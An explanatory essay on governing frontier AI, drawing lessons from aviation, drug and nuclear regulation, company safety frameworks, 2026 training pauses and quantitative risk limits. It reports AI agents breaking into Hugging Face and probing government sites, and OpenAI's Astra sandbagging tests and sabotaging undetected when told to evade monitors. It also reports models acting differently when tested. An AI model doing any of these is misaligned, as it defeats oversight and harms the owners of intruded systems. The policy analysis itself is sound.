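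Frontier AI lacks slow-changing designs, since developers replace their models within months. A new model inherits much of its predecessor's design, so experience with the old one is of some use, but the new model may have dangerous abilities that the old one lacked. If a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, a year of using it safely is weak evidence that a successor with that ability will be safe.

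Small AI failures are common. Developers often have complete logs of what a model did, and they can fix every copy running on their own computers at the same time. But they learn little about biological weapons or loss of control from most everyday failures, such as an invented legal citation. The break-in at Hugging Face was more instructive, because OpenAI's agents did something seriously unauthorised and the damage was bearable.

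Engineers can calculate the load a wing will bear, but nobody can yet reliably predict what an AI model will do by inspecting its parameters. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Regulators can easily find the few frontier developers, but finding them is no longer enough once a company publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters). Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and the company cannot recall the copies.

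It is less clear whether one AI company's accident would hurt the others. A plane crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, so airlines have a reason to care about their rivals' safety. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers of the company that caused it, and other companies' customers might carry on as before. Fear of regulation could still give AI companies a reason to care about their rivals' safety, as it did for nuclear operators after Three Mile Island.

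Public pressure is the most hopeful of the six. AI and data centres mattered to many voters in November, although no AI accident has yet killed people on the scale of the 1937 poisoning. But some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than safety.

### Adversaries, breadth of use and second chances

The table doesn't capture another difference between frontier AI and the three industries. They became safer mainly by preventing accidents, whereas several of the worst AI scenarios involve deliberate attacks. Unlike metal fatigue, an attacker looks for a new weak point after engineers have repaired the old one. Aviation also faced this problem on 11 September 2001, when hijackers took over four airliners that had nothing mechanically wrong with them. The record of past accidents had given little warning, and Congress created a separate security agency within ten weeks. For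 AI, a long period without a major attack may only mean that nobody capable has tried yet.

General-purpose models are also much harder to test than aircraft or drugs. An airliner carries people and cargo, and a drug treats particular illnesses, so regulators know roughly what to test. Doctors prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved, but any harm falls mostly on their own patients. The same AI model may help a student with homework, run a company's software and advise a criminal, and tests designed for one of these uses may reveal nothing about the others.

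Frontier AI differs most seriously from these industries in that its first disaster could be too large to learn from. A little over 100 deaths led to the drug law of 1938, and 128 deaths helped bring about the FAA. Society could absorb those losses and improve afterwards. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone changed a rule, and after a severe loss of control over AI, people might not be able to change the rules at all. For these dangers, regulators have to rely on tests, theory and near misses, and Downer's work shows how much tests and theory can fail to reveal.

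### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for ideas about AI. They cover the early history of nuclear technology, rivalry between states, international agreements and domestic safety rules. They stress differences such as the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of monitoring software. They also note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the one about nuclear dangers that followed Hiroshima.

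Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies are so different. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and see that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious controls. Finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

The works on domestic safety are fairly optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven methods. Some of that optimism may reflect how Hatz selected them, since the review includes only works that draw on nuclear experience and make recommendations for AI. Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in that its worst accidents are rare and severe, but this also makes it the industry where it is hardest to show that safety methods work.

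### When safety rules suppress a useful technology

Safety rules can also do harm by making something useful too expensive. Critics of American nuclear regulation think this happened to reactors, whose construction costs rose several-fold between the late 1960s and the 1980s. If they are right, the rules may have caused deaths, because air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl.

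The critics' best evidence is that the NRC changed its requirements while plants were under construction, especially after Three Mile Island. Builders had to redo finished work and pay interest during the delays. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found much milder cost increases in many places outside the United States, and falling costs in South Korea. Rising costs therefore do not seem to be inherent in the technology. Other researchers objected that the comparison left out interest during construction, which makes slow projects look cheaper than they were. South Korea is also a questionable model because investigators there discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

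Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, attribute less of the increase in costs to regulation. Indirect costs such as engineering and supervision made up more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules; productivity on building sites also fell. Regulation may still have contributed to the indirect costs, since stricter rules require more engineering and supervision. But utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

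Regulation probably caused a substantial part of the increase, and the most avoidable part came from changing the rules during construction. An AI agency should find that mistake easier to avoid. A reactor can take ten years to build, whereas developers release new models every few months, so the agency could often apply a new rule to the next model without making anyone rebuild the last one. It would still have to account for what people lose when a useful model arrives late, such as one that would have sped up the search for a new medicine.

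## What AI companies do without being forced

Late or badly designed rules would matter less if AI companies managed the dangers themselves, and they already do some of this. Most leading frontier developers have published a safety framework, which is a company's own rules for testing its models and deciding what safeguards they need. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish one, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had chosen. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. By then, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published one as promised.

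These frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. But the law lets each company decide most of what goes in its framework, so a developer that wants to avoid fines has a reason to promise little.

### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks require a company to have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain dangerous ability. Applying a framework takes five steps.

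1. Capability threshold. The company describes a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.
2. Test. It checks whether a new model has reached that level, using exercises, outside experts or both.
3. Required safeguard. If the model has reached the threshold, or the company can't rule it out, stronger protections against misuse and theft must follow.
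4. Decision. Executives judge whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training the model or to release it.
5. Publication. The company publishes some of its results and reasoning.

Companies use capability thresholds instead of risk estimates. A company has to judge only whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, not how likely one is. This is practical while nobody has trustworthy probabilities, but it doesn't establish how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

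### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

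According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In a test that experts ran against a well-protected browser, it built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

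OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were strong enough. It trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The real danger should be much lower because OpenAI also filters requests, restricts suspicious accounts and reserves the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. It also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop unauthorised actions.

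OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. But OpenAI says Astra is much less inclined to misbehave. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when the model can hide what it is doing.

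The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict the finished product, at some commercial cost. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no number, so an outsider can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

### Anthropic's change of policy

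Anthropic's earlier policies committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks every developer should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own commitments differ most clearly on automated AI research. The threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this point should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and published reports, but it does not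 guarantee that the result will be safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make that case for their own models, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that it could still choose to pause in such a race.

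The new policy adds some openness in exchange. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve it, but if their case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and a separate trust must also agree. Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, though *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that they are not hard commitments.

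*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change. According to the post, Anthropic was responsible for people's belief that it would pause under some conditions whatever its rivals did. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, worried that without clear lines, risk could rise gradually and nobody would react. Both have a point. The old pledge may not have survived a real test, but it was the easiest one for outsiders to check.

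### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The most detailed rating is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have reached 52% by matching the best framework on each criterion. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on risk or specified which model abilities would make it stop development.

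The criteria resemble the risk management framework that SaferAI proposes, so a low score partly measures how far a company's approach differs from SaferAI's. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published the same month, used a different method and also gave poor grades. A panel of experts graded eight companies on their frameworks and their wider safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company did better than a D on preparing for existential risks.

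Both ratings came out before Anthropic changed its policy and OpenAI released Astra. SaferAI rated what companies had written, so a company could raise its score by adding a promise it later broke.

### Why slowing down alone is hard

Anthropic explained its new policy as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies that each pursue their own interest all end up worse off. It argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

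The table shows the problem with two companies and invented payoffs. Higher numbers are better, and Company A's payoff comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together, for 3 points each, than race together, for 1 point each. But A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race. Promises don't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise. A fine of 2 points for racing would help. Slowing down would then be better for A in both cases, because racing would get it 2 points instead of 3 if B slows down, and −1 instead of 0 if B races.

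This result depends heavily on the 4 points assigned to racing alone. A company might value racing alone less if it expects its lead to be short or worries about the catastrophe it could cause. If racing alone is worth only 2 points, a company should slow down when it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will too, so the companies mainly need a way to check on each other. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense in that case. If racing alone is worth 4, Anthropic would gain by breaking the promise as soon as its competitors slowed down.

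The payoffs leave out the public, who would bear most of the harm. Two companies could both be happy to race even if everyone else wanted them to stop. Real companies can also slow down gradually and respond to what their rivals do, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-round game. However, antitrust authorities could see an explicit agreement to slow down as a cartel.

### The pauses of 2026

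The first set of payoffs, under which no company would pause on its own, does not always apply. OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its work in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, the company also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release.

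OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run of this kind on 28 August, but four days later it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It permanently deactivated another unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of the new precautions, uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and it acknowledged that the precautions came at great cost and delayed its research.

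Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had halted external tests of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had again stopped training its latest models in late September and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

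These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible, but they were easier to make than the one Anthropic no longer promises. After a break-in, a company that carries on as before risks lawsuits, new laws and another embarrassing incident, so racing becomes less attractive. Two weeks is a small part of the few months between major models, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in the meantime. Anthropic was also slowing some of its work that summer, so OpenAI lost less by pausing than it would have against a rival at full speed. A year-long pause over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone would be a much harder test of restraint.

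### How nuclear operators police one another

The strongest precedent for self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American reactor operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes people on loan from other operators, who know what a well-run plant looks like and can take good ideas home. The team spends about two weeks watching the staff at work, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The chief executives learn one another's ratings at an annual meeting, which is uncomfortable for those with poor ratings. The ratings also affect the premiums that operators pay to an insurer they own together. INPO does not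 publish the ratings, which probably makes staff more candid but also prevents the public from checking INPO's work.

Pressure from other operators had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to make the necessary changes. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then gave the owner's board a damning account of how the company was managed, and its top executives soon left. Rees thinks the threat of action by the NRC gave INPO much of its influence.

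A typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. The NRC was also demanding improvements then, so it is hard to know how much of the drop was due to INPO. Both organisations could miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

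Simpson, Ortega and Trager's Oxford study, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), concludes that industry groups have been key to safety in both aviation and nuclear power. They think AI industry groups could also make good use of the companies' expertise and resources. Their recommendations are for national regulators as well as industry, which fits what happened at Peach Bottom.

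Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It is the AI industry's closest equivalent to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but it lacks most of INPO's features.

| Feature | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every operator of an American power reactor | Six large companies, not including xAI |
| Sharing of safety information | Yes | Yes, by agreement |
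| Inspections by other members | Yes | None announced |
| Ratings that chief executives see | Yes | None announced |
| Effect on insurance premiums | Yes | None announced |
| Regulator that can shut members down | Yes, the NRC | No equivalent in the United States |

The Forum could start inspections without waiting for Congress. But its members would worry about trade secrets, with more reason than the nuclear operators had. Most American electricity companies had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so a company did not lose customers by helping another run its reactor better. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers. They might accept outside inspectors bound by confidentiality more readily than one another's engineers.

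### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor should also check the monitoring, and a board committee should read the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

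The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass audits that examined quite different things.

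A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December, its members and the companies agreed on dates for the next steps, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

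This timetable is fast, but the order is awkward. Auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and the board committee may have to review compliance before anyone has had time to apply them. An auditor could help write the standards, but would then be checking its own work.

In an earlier set of pledges, made in 2023, companies promised President Biden that they would test their models, share information and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. They made some progress on testing and cybersecurity, and less on public reporting. After Trump won the 2024 election, the news site FedScoop asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep their promises. According to its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only some committed to doing so, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

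The new accord is easier to check because it has dates. In January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. None of the accord's four layers includes publishing the audits. Doing so would be even more useful, because each company could see whether its competitors were being careful before deciding whether to slow down.

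## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

When OpenAI decided that its safeguards for Astra would "sufficiently minimize" the danger of cyberattacks, it had no number to compare that danger with. Regulators of older technologies also have to decide how much danger the public should accept, and they disagree about whether a number can express it. The NRC has numerical goals for a whole reactor and the FAA has a numerical limit for each catastrophic failure, while the FDA weighs each drug separately.

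### Reactors and everyday dangers

For about two decades, American regulators approved reactors without calculating how risky they were. They assumed a severe accident, required the design to withstand it, and added further barriers in case their assumptions were wrong. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of the reactors used in the United States.

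The NRC's 1986 safety goals compare the risk from a reactor with risks people already face. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The NRC estimated that about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the first goal limits the risk to about 5 in 10 million a year.

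An engineer can't design a pump from a limit on deaths a mile away, so the NRC's staff derived targets for the plant itself. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to check whether a plant meets these targets. They draw an event tree that starts with a fault and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail, then multiply the probabilities along each path. The example below uses invented figures for a plant that loses its outside electricity supply.

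| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of getting this far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power fails | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| The emergency generators also fail | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Staff can't restore cooling in time, and the core melts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The containment building fails early | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200,000 |

This sequence alone meets both targets. But a real assessment adds up many sequences, and three as likely as this one would push the plant past both. Engineers also have to estimate the probability of each failure given what has already gone wrong. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut the grid connection and the resulting tsunami flooded the generators. An engineer who treated those two failures as independent would have multiplied two small probabilities, when the second was actually close to 1.

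The NRC uses the targets mainly to judge its own rules. In 1990, it decided that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and a decade later it told its staff to make clear that the targets were not limits. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* says American operators must demonstrate that they meet the targets, which overstates the targets' legal force.

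Britain sets firmer limits, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A nuclear plant's risk to a member of the public is unacceptable if the chance of death is above 1 in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, a principle common in British safety regulation requires the operator to keep reducing it until the cost of doing so would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

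The American goals leave out some harms that people care about, such as contaminated land. After Fukushima, the NRC chose to update its guidance on economic costs instead of adding a goal. The goals also treat one accident that kills 1,000 people as no worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee had proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. Anyone who sets a limit for AI will have to decide whether to give large accidents extra weight, because AI's worst scenarios are single enormous events.

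### Aircraft and medicines

The FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each way an aircraft could fail, not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but it gave engineers a consistent target.

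The FDA has no such number for medicines. It considers how serious the illness is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps, and whether doctors can control its dangers. In 1998 it approved thalidomide, which had caused the birth defects of the early 1960s, for a painful complication of leprosy, though it would not have approved a sedative with the same dangers. Patients with the complication had few good alternatives, and the manufacturer had to run a strict programme to prevent pregnancies.

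Weighing risks against benefits case by case works well for medicines because the person who takes the risk usually gets the benefit and can refuse the drug. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have agreed to the risk. Their position is closer to that of people who live near a nuclear reactor, which is a reason to prefer a general limit for catastrophic AI risks.

Benefits still matter in setting the limit, but they are hard to measure. Maritime regulators have used company revenue as a stand-in for an industry's benefits. Koessler and colleagues point out that using revenue for AI would miss much of what it might contribute to science.

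### Why tests cannot prove a very low risk

If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* trials with no failures.

| Claim to prove | Failure-free record needed | What that would take |
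|---|---|---|
| A drug causes a certain side effect in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients | A large clinical trial |
| Reactors damage their cores less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | About 320 years for America's 94 reactors |
| An aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340 years for 1,000 aircraft that never land |

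Regulators therefore combine tests with other kinds of evidence. Aircraft makers add calculations and, as Downer stresses, long experience with similar aircraft. They must also avoid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic. Nuclear regulators require several barriers, wide safety margins and emergency plans, partly because the calculation might be wrong. The FDA collects reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, because use by millions of patients can reveal some that tests on 3,000 could not.

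AI developers can run millions of automated tests cheaply, which makes the 3/*p* rule less daunting, but the rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Blocking 3 million attempts in a row shows that a safeguard's failure rate is below one in a million only for similar attacks, and a criminal will look for a different kind. Developers also have to restart the count for each new model, unless they can show that the old results still apply.

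### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of harm. A model can become more dangerous even if its capabilities stay the same, for example if more criminals can get access to it or if hospitals have weaker defences.

Koessler and colleagues would use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A developer would choose a risk threshold, work out which abilities would push the risk past it, and then make most decisions by testing for those abilities. Setting the capability threshold still requires a risk estimate, but a release doesn't depend entirely on a new one. They think that, until risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

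The main advantage of a risk threshold is that the developer sets it in advance. A company that has already committed to a 1% limit can't decide, after finding a 2% risk, that 2% is fine. But it could still understate the risk as 0.9%. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that different experts estimate different steps so that no single person controls the total. Even an honest company would lack some information it needs, because intelligence agencies know more about who might attack.

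*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* uses the estimate more directly. It pairs test scores with required safeguards based on the limit on risk, so any two of the three determine the third. Suppose a model without safeguards would add 4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the limit is 1 point. The safeguards must then prevent at least three-quarters of the added risk. If the best available safeguards prevent only half, the developer has to limit the model's abilities so that it would add no more than 2 points without safeguards.

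For harms that are hard to value in money, the framework would let a developer describe an outcome in words and limit only its probability. Its example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit seems very generous, but because it is explicit, people can at least argue about it.

A limit on the risk a model adds also needs a baseline. If developers compare each new model with those already available, the total risk can gradually rise. Under a rule that let each model add 0.1 percentage points, thirty models could add 3 points while all of them complied. Each developer could also excuse its own recklessness by pointing to its competitors'. A limit on the total for all frontier models would avoid this, but a regulator would then have to divide it among rival companies. Rocket launches offer a small precedent,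 since the FAA replaced its separate limits on the risks from debris, toxic gases and blast with one limit for all three combined.

### Attempts to estimate AI risk

The most detailed public estimates so far concern cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of causing $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI attracts 50 more groups and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $45 million.

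To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine experts to suppose that attackers had a model able to solve a particular hacking exercise, and to estimate the four quantities again for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The experts made their estimates, discussed them and revised them, a procedure called a Delphi study. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model told to play several different experts. The researchers then drew random values from the estimates repeatedly, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to get a range of possible losses.

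The AI available in autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It reduced the expected damage from elite espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think these reductions were partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those they started from.

The human experts had problems too. One seems to have ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate a third as large, although the question was how much AI would help. For the ransomware scenario, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. The model also leaves out any improvement in defences. Murray and colleagues are clearly right to advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

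*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 GovAI paper by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, reports a pilot survey of security experts and successful forecasters about worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. On the assumption that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level attack code, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These figures depend on that assumption, so they don't establish how likely such an attack is.

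The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters about the risk from biological weapons for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If AI reached that level but models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory, the estimate was 0.4%. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that one model had already done so before the survey was published. A risk estimate depends on forecasts of AI progress as well as knowledge of biology, and the experts may have been good judges only of the biology.

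Past losses are only a weak check on any of this. The cyber insurer Resilience reports in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) that it had no losses from AI-specific attacks in the first half of the year. That category includes attacks such as tricking a company's AI system but excludes ordinary fraud that criminals improved with AI. Phishing and related fraud grew from 18% of the insurer's losses in early 2024 to 85% in early 2026. This fits the prediction about phishing, though one insurer's customers may not be typical.

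The largest potential disasters have no precedent. A report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that leaves 100 million Americans without power for a week. That would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a power grid so far.

### Is a bad estimate worse than none?

NASA's risk estimate for the space shuttle is a good example of a number that did harm. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some of the engineers said 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' figure had little analysis behind it, but it made the programme sound extraordinarily safe. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily produce a number like that.

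The first major reactor risk assessment is a more encouraging example. Reviewers found in 1978 that the 1975 study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk, while regulators had concentrated on huge pipe breaks. Its estimates of total risk were unreliable, but it had ranked the dangers better than the experts' usual judgement did.

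Murray and colleagues similarly argue that publishing uncertain figures lets other experts see exactly where they disagree. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that so many small estimates were worth the trouble, and guessed that asking experts directly about the total would be more accurate. That may be true, because multiplying four estimates that are each twice the true value gives a result 16 times too high. But a single overall guess doesn't show reviewers which part to correct. Researchers could ask experts for both kinds of estimate, using attacks common enough to check the answers within a year or two.

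A regulator that uses expert estimates also has to decide how to combine them. Suppose that eight experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and a ninth puts it at 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 1.2%, so a model would meet a 1% limit only if the regulator used the median. The NRC uses means, which give weight to a lone pessimist, who might be the only one to have understood the danger or might be wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts can also give too much weight to a recent, vivid failure. Estimates made just after the Hugging Face break-in may therefore have been too high.

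Rough risk estimates are better than none if the people who produce them show their working and give a range. Developers can already use them to compare safeguards or decide which abilities to test for, but the estimates can't yet support a rule that approves a model at 0.9% risk and blocks it at 1.1%.

### Who should choose the limit

The NRC's expert advisory committee regarded setting safety criteria as mainly a social and political task. The wide spread of official limits supports that view, because engineering alone can't explain it. One survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varied 100,000-fold by industry and country, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

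Developers know their models best, but they earn money from a release while outsiders bear most of the danger. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit on acceptable risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* agrees, but proposes that, until a regulator sets a limit, each developer should publish its own and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

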